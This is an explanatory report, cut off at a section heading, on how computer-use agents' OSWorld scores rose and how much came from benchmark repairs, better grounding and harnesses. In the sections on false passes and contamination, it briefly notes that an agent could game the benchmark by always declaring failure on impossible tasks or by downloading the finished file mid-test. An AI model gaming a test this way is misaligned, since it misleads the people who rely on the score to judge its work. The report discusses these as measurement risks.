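# Forecasting the progress of computer-use agents after the one-time gains

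## What are computer-use agents, and how is their progress measured?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating ordinary software through its interface. It receives an image of the screen, decides what to do next, and issues a mouse click, a keystroke or sometimes a piece of code. Because it uses the same windows and menus as a person, it needs no special connection to each program, and in principle it can take on any work that people do at a desktop, such as filling in forms, correcting spreadsheets or filing expense claims. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial products that can operate desktop applications for a user.

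The best-known test of these agents is OSWorld, a collection of tasks on a Linux desktop. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *OSWorld* that the best model of the time completed 12.24% of the tasks. By August 2026, the best verified scores were 86.0% for a single model and 90.2% for a system built from several parts. A forecast for the next year or two depends on whether the causes of this rise can continue. Developers trained stronger models with more computing power, which they can presumably do again. They also wrote better programs around the models and made the models' clicks more accurate, and the benchmark's maintainers repaired faulty tasks, but it is much less clear that these improvements can be repeated.

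### One task, step by step

An agent has two parts, a model and a harness, which take turns in a loop. The model is a large neural network that takes in text and images and returns text. The harness is the program around the model that gives it observations and tools, carries out its actions and manages its memory of what has happened.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a task of typical length in its review of OSWorld. An image is open in GIMP, a free image editor, and the instruction asks the agent to fill the background layer with green and leave the object layer as it is. The shortest route takes six actions. A run might go like this:

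1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the instruction and a general description of the setup (what machine this is, which actions are available, how to report that the work is finished).
2. The model writes out some reasoning: the panel on the right lists two layers, the object layer is the active one, so the background needs selecting first. It ends with an action. In OSWorld this is a line of Python for pyautogui, a package that moves the mouse and presses keys from code, and here it amounts to "click at 1710 across, 642 down".
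3. The harness runs that line on the machine, takes a fresh screenshot and sends it back. The background layer is now highlighted.
4. Several more rounds follow the same pattern: a click on the colour swatch, the code for green, a confirmation, the Edit menu, the menu entry that fills the layer.
5. The last screenshot shows green behind an intact object. The model returns a message that the task is complete, and the harness stops.

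A click one row too high in step 2 would leave the object layer selected, so the green would cover the object. Choosing the right place on the screen for an intended action is called grounding. Xie and colleagues attributed the low scores of 2024 mainly to weak grounding and gaps in knowledge of how programs work.

Besides screenshots, some harnesses give the agent the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons, fields and labels in a window. Agents can also write scripts instead of clicking. Another OSWorld task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a short script can do with hardly any use of the mouse. According to Epoch AI, about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal (a window for typed commands), and in a further 30% scripts can replace much of the intended clicking. An OSWorld score therefore measures both clicking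 and coding, in proportions that vary from agent to agent.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from first observation to last action. Rollouts are used in both testing and training. Developers start with a base model, a general model with no training specific to computer use, and then commonly apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each rollout, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Xie and colleagues built OSWorld's infrastructure to support this kind of learning as well as evaluation, with many virtual machines running in parallel.

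After training, developers can still use more computation on each task, called inference compute, for longer reasoning, more steps or several attempts. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows the effect of allowing more steps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps per task, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The leaderboard is a copy of the OSWorld team's workbook of results, kept by Yutori, a company that builds its own agents.

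The harness can matter as much as any of this. *StateAct*, a new harness, raised a 31-billion-parameter model's score on the repaired version of OSWorld from 66.9% to 81.1% with no change to the model, according to its developers. Because a score measures the model and harness together, the OSWorld team sorts entries into general models, which have broad abilities including computer use; specialized models, which are trained for computer use in particular; and agentic frameworks, which combine several models in a workflow, often with one that plans and another that finds the place to click.

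### What OSWorld checks

OSWorld contains 369 tasks, but most runs use 361 because eight depend on Google Drive and often fail to start properly. The tasks use mostly free software, including the LibreOffice office suite, GIMP, the Thunderbird mail program, the Chrome browser, a code editor and a media player. About a third involve more than one application. The tasks are short; Epoch AI cites a median time of two minutes for the human testers, and only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions. The testers were college students, who completed 72.36% of the tasks.

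Each task comes with a configuration file that sets the machine's starting state and with a script that inspects the machine afterwards. The script checks only the final state, so an agent gets full credit for reaching the right result by an unusual route but no credit for completing most of the task. About 8% of tasks are impossible, usually because the application lacks the requested feature, and the correct response is to report this.

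Checking the end state makes scoring easy and fairly objective, but it doesn't show why an agent failed. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) tries to recover that information by dividing over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals. Language models calibrated against human annotations judge each subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, against 83.4% on OSWorld. The two tests count different things, so the gap should be read cautiously, but it is a reason not to treat an end-state score as the share of tasks an agent completes without mistakes along the way.

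On 28 July 2025 the team behind the benchmark, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, released a repaired edition, described in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The team corrected tasks that users had reported as faulty, moved the test to cloud machines so that a full run takes under an hour, and re-ran the leading agents under the same settings. It also opened a leaderboard of verified results. The team normally produces these results itself by running code that developers hand over, but trusted institutions may instead submit their own recordings for the team to check.

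The repair of OSWorld changed most of the task instructions, and according to Epoch AI the team has since changed about another 10% of them. Many people still call the repaired version "OSWorld", so scores reported without a date and a version are only loosely comparable.

### OSWorld 2.0

By mid-2026, the best agents had little room left to improve on two-minute tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced these with 108 longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as before. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the old benchmark.

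One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial, use an old-fashioned reimbursement portal, find the right amount among messy receipts, and trace the order through an email account and a bank account. Halfway through, a new email changes the task. Some employee details appear only in an earlier report, and the files don't contain enough information to resolve one inconsistency, so the agent has to ask the user, played by a simulator with a limited set of answers. To make such tasks repeatable, the team built its own copies of 31 web services, from banking to team chat.

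Scoring also changed. An average of 27.25 checks per task examine the final state. Programs perform most of them, and a language model using a yes-or-no checklist performs the rest, which account for 11.53% of the total score. Binary completion is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every check. The partial score is the average share of a task's checks that an agent passes, with some checks weighted more heavily. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the launch results, had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary completion of 20.6%, or about 22 of the 108 tasks. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

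Neither figure can be calculated from the other. If an agent had the same independent chance of passing each of 27 equal checks, it would finish only a quarter of the tasks at 95% per check (0.95 to the 27th power is 0.25) and practically none at 54.8%. Opus 4.8 finished a fifth of them, so it must have made many errors in some tasks and none in others. Binary completion is the more useful measure for unattended work, since a claim form with one wrong field may be returned.

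### The record of scores

The table below lists leading scores by date. "Single" means a general or specialized model in a plain harness, and "multi-part" means an agentic framework. The main source for OSWorld-Verified is Yutori's copy of the official workbook, which runs to 7 August 2026. Developers also publish scores they measured themselves. The trade publication R&D World (2026) compiled several of these in June, and Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists later ones. The March figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 comes secondhand from a blog, Future Humanism (2026), so it deserves less weight. The OSWorld 2.0 scores come from Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5.1, as relayed by the software company Vellum, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives that model's result.

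| Date | Benchmark version | System | Kind | Score | Run or checked by | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apr 2024 | OSWorld | Best model at launch | Single | 12.24% | OSWorld team | Xie and colleagues |
| 28 Jul 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | Single | 43.9% | OSWorld team | Yutori |
| 28 Jul 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | GTA1 with o3 | Multi-part | 53.1% | OSWorld team | Yutori |
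| 4 Oct 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts per task | Multi-part | 69.9% | OSWorld team | Yutori |
| 31 Oct 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single | 62.9% | OSWorld team | Yutori |
| 11 Dec 2025 | OSWorld-Verified | Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts per task | Multi-part | 72.6% | OSWorld team | Yutori |
| 5 Mar 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | GPT-5.4 | Single | 75% | OpenAI | Future Humanism |
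| 20 Apr 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Holo3-35B-A3B | Single | 80.4% | OSWorld team | Yutori |
| 21 May 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Pointer Agent with Opus 4.7 | Multi-part | 83.6% | OSWorld team | Yutori |
| Jun 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | Single | 85.4% | Anthropic | R&D World |
| 25 Jul 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Multi-part | 90.2% | OSWorld team | Yutori |
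| 1 Aug 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | Single | 86.0% | OSWorld team | Yutori |
| 3 Aug 2026 | OSWorld-Verified | Qwen3.8 Max | Single | 86.1% | Alibaba | Steel.dev |
| Jun 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 20.6% binary, 54.8% partial | OSWorld team | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| 1 Sep 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, August tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | Single | 41.7% binary, 77.9% partial | Anthropic | Vellum |
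| 3 Sep 2026 | OSWorld 2.0, offline part of the August tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Single | 72.6% partial | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Small differences between scores in this record mean little, because almost every verified entry rests on a single run. When the team ran Holo3 twice, the standard deviation was 2.2 points, close to the 2.6-point gap between Claude Opus 5 (83.4%) and Claude Fable 5 (86.0%). Scores reported by developers can also rise without a new model. Anthropic first reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and later replaced this with a result almost six points higher from a revised harness, as Steel.dev notes.

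The OSWorld 2.0 entries are even harder to compare. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on an August 2026 release with modified tasks and grading. Older models also score higher under those conditions. Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 70.6% in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), and Claude Fable 5 has 72.9% and 66.1%. So the doubling of binary completion between June and September, from 20.6% to 41.7%, surely includes some real progress, but these two numbers aren't enough to tell how much. Partial scores can also hide differences in how many tasks agents finish. Simular's agent Sai had a partial score of 73.0%, almost the same as Fable 5's 72.9%, but finished only 28.25% of tasks, compared with 36.1% for Fable 5.

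The last months of 2026 have added little to the record. Qwen3.8 Max's 86.1% still led the self-reported scores on OSWorld-Verified when Steel.dev checked its entry on 10 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) report results on tests of coding, business workflows and professional work, but neither includes an OSWorld score. Researchers keep publishing harder tests. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes one from 27 November that covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and on which agents remain well behind people.

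### Gains that come once and gains that can repeat

A one-time gain is an improvement that lifts scores once and cannot be had again by spending more on the same thing. A scaling driver is an input that can keep growing and keeps raising performance as it grows. A small model makes the difference concrete:

score = (1 − e) × logistic(ability − difficulty)

Here e is the share of tasks that correct work cannot pass, for instance because the checking script expects a wrong answer. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into a rate between 0 and 1. It gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and flattens out towards either end. The formula treats all tasks as equally hard, whereas a real mixture of easy and hard tasks would stretch the curve, but it is good enough for seeing how the causes interact.

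If a benchmark has e = 0.1 and an agent's true success rate on the tasks that can be passed is 60%, the agent scores 0.9 × 60%, or 54%. If the benchmark's maintainers then repair every faulty task, e falls to zero and the score rises to 60% even though the agent has not changed, and further repairs cannot raise the score.

At a 60% success rate on the repaired benchmark, the agent's ability is about 0.41 units above the difficulty. If the benchmark then stays the same and the agent improves by one unit, the margin becomes 1.41 and the score rises to 80%. A second unit raises the score to 92%, and a third to 97%. These equal improvements in ability add 20 points, then 12, then 5, so a curve that flattens near the top is not by itself evidence that progress in ability has slowed.

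Repair is the clearest one-time gain. Better harnesses and more accurate clicking are also one-time gains if each adds a fixed amount to ability and then runs out. For example, an agent that already hits the right button 99 times in 100 can gain little from better aim. The candidates for scaling drivers are RL compute, stronger base models and inference compute, but we need evidence to tell whether each will keep producing gains. The distinction between one-time gains and scaling drivers is not perfectly sharp, because a series of harness improvements will look from outside like steady growth.

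The score alone does not show which of these causes produced a rise. In the example, repairing the faulty tasks raised the agent's score from 54% to 60%. If those tasks had been left in place, about 0.29 units of extra ability would have produced the same rise. The two explanations support quite different forecasts.

Uncertainty about e also affects estimates of ability most at the high scores the best agents now reach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% nine months later. If every task can be passed, that rise is a gain of about 1.3 units of ability. If e is 0.1, about the largest value compatible with the 90.2% result, it is a gain of 2.2. This is one aspect of saturation, the point at which a benchmark's scores are too near its ceiling to tell better agents apart. OSWorld 2.0 is still on the steep part of the curve, where one more unit of ability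 would raise an agent's binary completion from 41.7% to about 66%. But the formula doesn't show that a unit of ability is as easy to gain on long tasks as on short ones.

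## How much of the rise came from repairing the benchmarks?

Repairing a benchmark can raise an agent's score without any change to the agent. One OSWorld task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. Either double-spacing the empty line between them or leaving it alone satisfies the request, but the original checking script didn't accept both. Once the script accepts both, some agents pass a task they used to fail. Replacing a website that blocks bots, or making sure a program has loaded before the task begins, has the same effect.

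### The repairs of 2025

XLANG Lab spent over 400 working hours checking OSWorld's tasks before the first release, but later collected more than 300 reports of problems. Many came from companies that used the benchmark, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. About ten people spent roughly two months working through the reports.

Some tasks broke because websites changed. A speed-testing site removed the export button that one task depended on, and a car rental site added a test to block bots. Timing caused other faults. One setup script pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document, which went wrong if the word processor was still loading. The team had also marked some tasks as impossible even though agents could do them in an unexpected way, such as by using an extension to change a code editor's background.

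The repairs mostly made it easier for correct work to pass. New scripts accepted small differences in colour and ignored currency signs in spreadsheet cells. One document check started giving partial credit, although the benchmark's scoring is usually all-or-nothing. The team replaced a heavily protected ticket site with a similar one and extended booking periods from four months to eight or more.

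XLANG Lab says it changed instructions only when necessary, to keep scores comparable with earlier ones, but according to Epoch AI most of the instructions changed. This matters because a clearer instruction makes the task easier, whereas a corrected grading script only gives credit for work that was already right.

### The same agents before and after

The cleanest way to measure the effect of the repairs is to run the same agent on the original and repaired versions of a benchmark. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) lists four such pairs of scores, including one for its own agent.

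| Agent | OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.9% | 27.4% | +0.5 |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.4% | 45.8% | +4.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5% | 41.8% | −0.7 |
| GTA1-7B with o3 | 45.2% | 53.1% | +7.9 |

The average change is 3.0 points. If these agents vary from run to run as much as Holo3 did (a standard deviation of 2.2 points), the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, so only GTA1's gain is clearly larger than the noise. The pairs also don't perfectly isolate the effect of the repairs, because the move to cloud machines came with them and the paper does not report who ran each test or whether the agents' code stayed the same.

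A separate estimate is similar in size. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined OSWorld shortly before the repaired edition appeared. They found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, and estimated that this lowered UI-TARS's score on that section by 28 points. Thirteen is 28% of 46, so the estimate amounts to assuming that the agent would have passed every broken task. Across all 369 tasks in the benchmark, the loss is at most 3.5 points.

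Repairs can lower scores as well as raise them. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares the same agents on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line. The average pass rate on one repaired programming task rose from 5% to 80%. On another it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. The old checker had accepted wrong output on that task because a faulty setup left it with nothing to compare the output against. A few badly broken tasks can therefore account for much of a repair's effect.

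### Faults that remain

Epoch AI's two reviewers judged that about 10% of tasks in the repaired OSWorld still had errors serious enough to make them invalid. One reviewer inspected every task and the other checked a random sample. In one task, the stored answer to a calculation is 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. In another, the instruction gives only the dates for a car rental, but the checking script also requires pick-up and return at noon. Some scripts are too lax. A task about zooming out of a spreadsheet counts as passed even if the agent shrinks the page to 10%, which is unreadable.

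About 10% of tasks also depend on live data from the internet, so their difficulty can change without any edit by the team. One script looks for a hotel at an exact position in the code of a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign of the page would make the task impossible to pass. The team has edited about a tenth of the instructions since July 2025, which may have made the test easier for later agents, but no before-and-after comparisons are available to measure the effect.

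In a more recent audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 published attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, 57 of them from the repaired OSWorld. They spread the sample across agents and, for OSWorld, across applications. Two language models from different companies reviewed each attempt's screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 attempts, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed in any way. Human agreement or a majority vote settled those 104, and the models' shared verdict settled the other 46.

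The verdict was wrong in 15.3% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% the agent had done the task and the checker rejected it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. On OSWorld the rate was 17.5% (10 of 57 attempts), but the sample is small, and the same method gives an interval of roughly 10% to 29%. The judgments were also difficult. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts that reviewers called wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one human group.

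Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't detect false passes, where a benchmark gives credit for work that is wrong or missing. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) points out that an agent can pass every impossible task by always declaring failure. An agent that did this without attempting any task would score about 8% on OSWorld, where the best model scored 12.24% in 2024. Outside computer use, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports that replaying 4,320 recorded attempts by tool-using agents against a clean database lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed the ranking of the agents. Without a similar check on OSWorld, an estimate of how much further repair would add to scores is incomplete, because correcting scripts that pass bad work would lower them.

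### Repairs to web benchmarks

Web-agent benchmarks have scored agents both too high and too low. WebArena consists of 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of shopping sites, forums and other web applications. Zhu and colleagues found that it overstated agents' scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points, partly because its text matching ignored irrelevant material in an answer and its language-model judge accepted empty replies on some tasks. But Dong and colleagues found that five of the 23 attempts in their sample that WebArena had marked as failures were correct. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), for which experts reviewed 1,302 attempts across five web benchmarks, also found that rule-based checkers tend to undercount successes.

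*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, replaced the loose text matching and added checks of the site's database after an agent changes something. It also requires agents to report their answers in a fixed format, which ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* page presents as a fix for both correct work marked as failed and incorrect work marked as passed. Even this version can no longer always be run in full. *Web$hell* (2026) had to leave out 23 tasks because the Wikipedia data could not be downloaded.

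The largest correction to web benchmarks lowered scores. Developers had reported high scores on WebVoyager, an earlier test on live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a test of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge the results. Success rates were far lower than those reported on WebVoyager, and many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. In October 2025, the best of 22 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reached only 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web.

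Since the tasks changed along with the grading, the drop doesn't measure grading errors alone. But WebVoyager's automatic judge clearly passed too many failed attempts. A secondhand summary in *Evaluation · Agents* gives it a false-positive rate of at least 45%, meaning it passed at least that share of the attempts that people considered failures. Repairing a benchmark can therefore lower agents' scores. OSWorld's repairs raised scores on balance because its reported faults were mostly obstacles to correct work.

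### Gains that stay with the benchmark

Developers can also raise a score by fitting an agent to the test. Test material may get into a model's training data (contamination), or developers may adjust an agent until it does well on public tasks (tuning). *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that agent benchmarks are especially vulnerable to tuning because they usually have only a few hundred tasks, and developers can build knowledge of particular tasks into an agent. It recommends keeping some tasks secret.

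OSWorld's tasks and expected results are public. Epoch AI rates its contamination risk as medium and notes that an agent could in principle download the finished file during a test, though it knows of no case where this happened. Researchers also openly train on the tasks. *ComputerSD* (2026) used 222 of the 361 tasks for both training and testing and held back the other 139 to see whether the improvement carried over. This design is reasonable as long as readers keep the results on the two sets of tasks separate.

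The best evidence that OSWorld scores don't fully carry over to other tasks comes from tasks that users made up. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two anonymous agents attempted each user's task side by side. CoAct-1, a multi-part system, had led XLANG Lab's July 2025 OSWorld results with 60.76%, compared with 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. But on their own tasks, users judged 52.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts correct and 41.8% of CoAct-1's. UI-TARS-1.5 did relatively better on tasks that resembled OSWorld than on those that didn't, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on both kinds.

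Tuning is one explanation, but users also brought a wider range of software, including Windows programs, and CoAct-1's figure rests on only 110 votes. The cause is similarly unclear in *OS-Omni* (2026), where three frontier models beat people on Linux, the system OSWorld uses, but the best results trail people by 25.6 points on macOS and 33.5 on iOS. Heavy practice on Linux tasks could explain this pattern, but so could the other platforms being harder for agents. These results are a good reason to discount OSWorld scores as a measure of general ability, but they don't show by how much.

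### The size of the repair effect

The effect of repairs can be roughly bounded. Scores rose about 74 points, from 12.24% in April 2024 to Claude Fable 5's 86.0% in August 2026. A repaired task helps only agents that can do it, so the same repairs add more points to Fable 5's score than to the scores of 2025 agents. In the formula given earlier, a repair multiplies every agent's score by the same factor.

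That factor averages 1.07 across the four pairs above and is largest for GTA1, at 1.17. Dividing Fable 5's 86.0% by each of these numbers shows that it would presumably score about 80% or 73% with the old faults still in place. The repairs of July 2025 therefore account for roughly 6 to 13 points of the 74-point rise.

The later edits add some uncertainty. If every changed instruction had made an impossible task possible, the edits would have added about another 9 points to Fable 5's score, bringing the total to around 21 points, or 29% of the rise. That estimate uses the most generous assumption at each step, and a tenth of the rise seems more likely. Epoch AI counted the edits when the best score was just under 70%, so there may have been more since. Still, scores for single models rose by 42 points after the main repair, from 43.9% to 86.0%, and the known edits could explain only a small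 part of that.

Further repair would add little to scores. Fable 5 fails 14% of tasks. If 17.5% of those failures were scored wrongly, as in the OSWorld part of the audit, correcting them would add 2.5 points. That estimate is probably too low, because real failures become rarer as agents improve but broken tasks remain, so wrong verdicts should make up a growing share of failures. At the high end, if all of the 10% of tasks with serious errors are impossible to pass, a full repair would add almost 10 points.

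Repairs can raise scores more than once, because each new benchmark has faults of its own. OSWorld 2.0 may be more sensitive to faults than its predecessor, because completing a task there means passing about 27 checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of rejecting correct work, 24% of perfectly completed tasks would count as failures (1 − 0.99^27). Fixing a few checks could therefore raise binary completion a good deal. But these repairs would again correct only the measurement, and the gain could not exceed the share of tasks that were wrongly scored.

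Better practice can also separate the effect of repairs from real progress. *OSWORLD 2.0* issues each correction as a new numbered release, with fixed versions of the tasks, websites and machine images, and compares scores only within a release. Anyone can then run an old agent on a new release and measure how much the repair changed its score. For the original OSWorld, this comparison is possible only from a handful of published pairs of scores. *Anchor* (2026) proposes to prevent many faults at the start by generating the instruction, the environment and the checker from one solved specification.

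## How much came from better harnesses and more accurate clicking?

More accurate clicking and better harnesses bring real gains because, unlike repairs to a benchmark, they improve the agent itself. These gains may still run out, since a developer can add a terminal to a harness only once.

### Inaccurate clicks in 2024

*OSWorld* analyzes 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. More than 75% involved inaccurate clicks. Another experiment in the paper gives an idea of how much accurate positions helped. GPT-4V completed 5.26% of tasks with only a screenshot and 12.17% when the harness also supplied the accessibility tree, which lists the position and size of each element. GPT-4o rose from 5.03% to 11.21%, but both Google models tested did worse with the extra text.

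The 75% figure overstates what more accurate clicking alone would have achieved, because a failed attempt can contain several other mistakes besides a bad click. Giving the two GPT models the locations of the buttons roughly doubled their scores, but GPT-4V still failed seven in every eight tasks.

### How developers train and test grounding

A grounding test measures only how accurately a model clicks. The model gets one screenshot and one instruction, such as "open the layers panel", and returns a point. Under the usual rule, which *DRS-GUI* (2026) follows, the answer is correct if the point falls inside a box around the target. ScreenSpot-Pro, the most widely reported hard test, has 1,581 items from 23 professional applications, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). Its targets are small and crowded together on high-resolution screens. OSWorld-G consists of single steps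 drawn from OSWorld tasks.

Developers usually train grounding in two stages. They show the model many screenshots with the correct answers, then apply RL, which rewards points that land on the target. *BiGrounder* (2026) used 100,000 examples for the first stage and 10,000 for the second. The training raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of Qwen3.5-9B, a recent base model, only from 65.2% to 65.7%, and its average over four tests from 76.3% to 77.7%. The base model had presumably already learned most of what this training could teach.

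A harness can also make clicks more accurate without retraining the model, by cropping the screenshot and enlarging the relevant part. The zooming method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, by 25.2 points and that of its successor, Qwen3-VL, by 13.9 points. The gains were largest for small icons. In computer-aided design programs, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons rose from 14.1% to 40.6%.

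### Grounding scores since 2024

GPT-4o scored 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, according to *AutoFocus* (2026). *MHVF* (2026) collects later published results. An early specialist model, OS-Atlas-7B, reached 31.0% with a simple zooming method and 48.1% with GPT-4o guiding where it looked. A newer 8-billion-parameter model reached 80.1% with zooming, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 87.9% with repeated cropping. These results come from different developers and settings, but those differences can't explain such a large rise.

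OSWorld-G is also getting close to its ceiling. *GroundAnything* (September 2026) reports 81.2%, up from 74.7% for the model it started from, and *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (November) reports 77.8%. On ScreenSpot-v2, an easier test where GroundAnything scores 95.6%, most differences no longer mean much. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) examined 58 published comparisons between a new model and its strongest rival of the same size. In 57% of them, the gap was at most 1.42 points, which the paper estimates a change of random seed can produce.

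Models still make pointing errors on harder tests. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 items that require very precise pointing in spreadsheets, long documents and 100 professional applications. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.2% overall and 97.6% on spreadsheets, but it hit the thin handle for resizing a row only 78.1% of the time. No leading model managed to place the cursor immediately before, after or between words in half of the attempts. Icons made up 38% of the items in professional applications and 57% of the failures there, which suggests that models often misinterpret symbols.

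Strong models can also fail to follow spatial instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 31–32% on *GUI-Primitives* (2026). Human annotators scored 96.9%, but they chose between only two candidates, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

General models have overtaken models specialized for clicking. The best specialist system in PointerBench scored 59.3%, almost 24 points below Fable 5. Attaching a separate clicking model to a general one made sense in 2025, but with the strongest current models it would usually make the agent's clicks less accurate.

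A score can also depend on the units a model uses for positions. Sacco and colleagues asked for pixels, but Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and scored 3.1%. Converting its answers to pixels raised the score to 78.1%. Adding this conversion to a harness gives a one-time gain of 75 points.

### What agents get wrong now

Dong and colleagues also looked at causes in their audit of 150 recorded failures. After removing wrong verdicts and unclear cases, they had 122 real failures across five benchmarks, and they assigned each one to the earliest mistake that made the attempt fail.

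| Kind of mistake | Failures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking and reacting to results | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning and following the instruction | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution, including grounding | 17 | 13.9% |
| Ambiguous | 8 | 6.6% |
| Other | 6 | 4.9% |

Only 9 of the 17 execution failures were wrong clicks. The most common mistake overall, with 36 cases, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results".

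The 2024 analysis's 75% and the audit's 7% are not comparable measures of clicking failures, because the analysis counted attempts that involved inaccurate clicks, whereas the audit allowed one cause per attempt. Some of the 36 repeated actions may have begun with a click that narrowly missed its target. The audit's labels are also uncertain, because the two language models that reviewed every attempt agreed only moderately on causes (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

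Still, the audit allows a rough estimate of how much more accurate clicking could add. Fable 5 fails 14% of OSWorld tasks. If wrong clicks cause 7.4% of those failures, eliminating them would raise its score by about one percentage point. If every repeated action was also a missed click, the gain would be about five points. The lower figure seems closer, because Fable 5 is newer than the audited agents and probably clicks more accurately.

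*OSWORLD 2.0* reports a similar pattern in long tasks, where its agents mostly failed by losing track of requirements, missing new information and not checking their work. Precision still matters in some of those tasks. In one, a pop-up window keeps moving while the agent thinks, so a click aimed correctly at the last screenshot misses. More accurate grounding would not solve this, because the agent needs to act faster or predict the movement.

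### The same model in different harnesses

The clearest evidence about harnesses comes from running one model in several of them. The table uses verified scores from Yutori, all with a 100-step limit, except the plain Opus 4.7 score, which comes from *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026). The last column converts each change into the ability units from the earlier formula, assuming every task can be passed.

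| Model | Plain harness | Other harness | Change in points | Change in ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 23.0% | Jedi-7B: 51.0% | +28.0 | +1.25 |
| o3 | 23.0% | GTA1: 53.1% | +30.1 | +1.33 |
| o3 | 23.0% | Agent S2.5: 56.0% | +33.0 | +1.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | Pointer Agent: 81.5% | +9.4 | +0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | Pointer Agent: 83.6% | +5.6 | +0.36 |

OpenAI's o3 was strong at reasoning but clicked inaccurately. In the Jedi system, o3 chooses each action and describes the target in words, and a small model trained for grounding finds where to click. The system has no code tools, so most of its 28-point gain presumably comes from more accurate clicking. The other two harnesses added only a few points more.

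These figures also help estimate how much of the long rise in scores came from more accurate clicking. The best score from screenshots alone in the original OSWorld paper was 5.80%, and Fable 5, which also works from screenshots, reached 86.0%, a rise of about 4.6 units of ability. GPT-4V gained about 0.9 units from the accessibility tree, and o3 gained 1.25 from Jedi. If newer models gained about as much by learning to click accurately, this accounts for between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the rise. The estimate is rough because the tree contains text as well as positions, and some of the rise came from repairs.

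Harnesses explain less of the rise in the single-model record, from 43.9% to 86.0% since July 2025. Single-model entries use neither code tools nor the accessibility tree, so the gain must come mainly from the models. Even a plain harness has settings to improve, though, and Anthropic's revised harness for Claude Mythos Preview added almost six points.

### Scripts, tools and the command line

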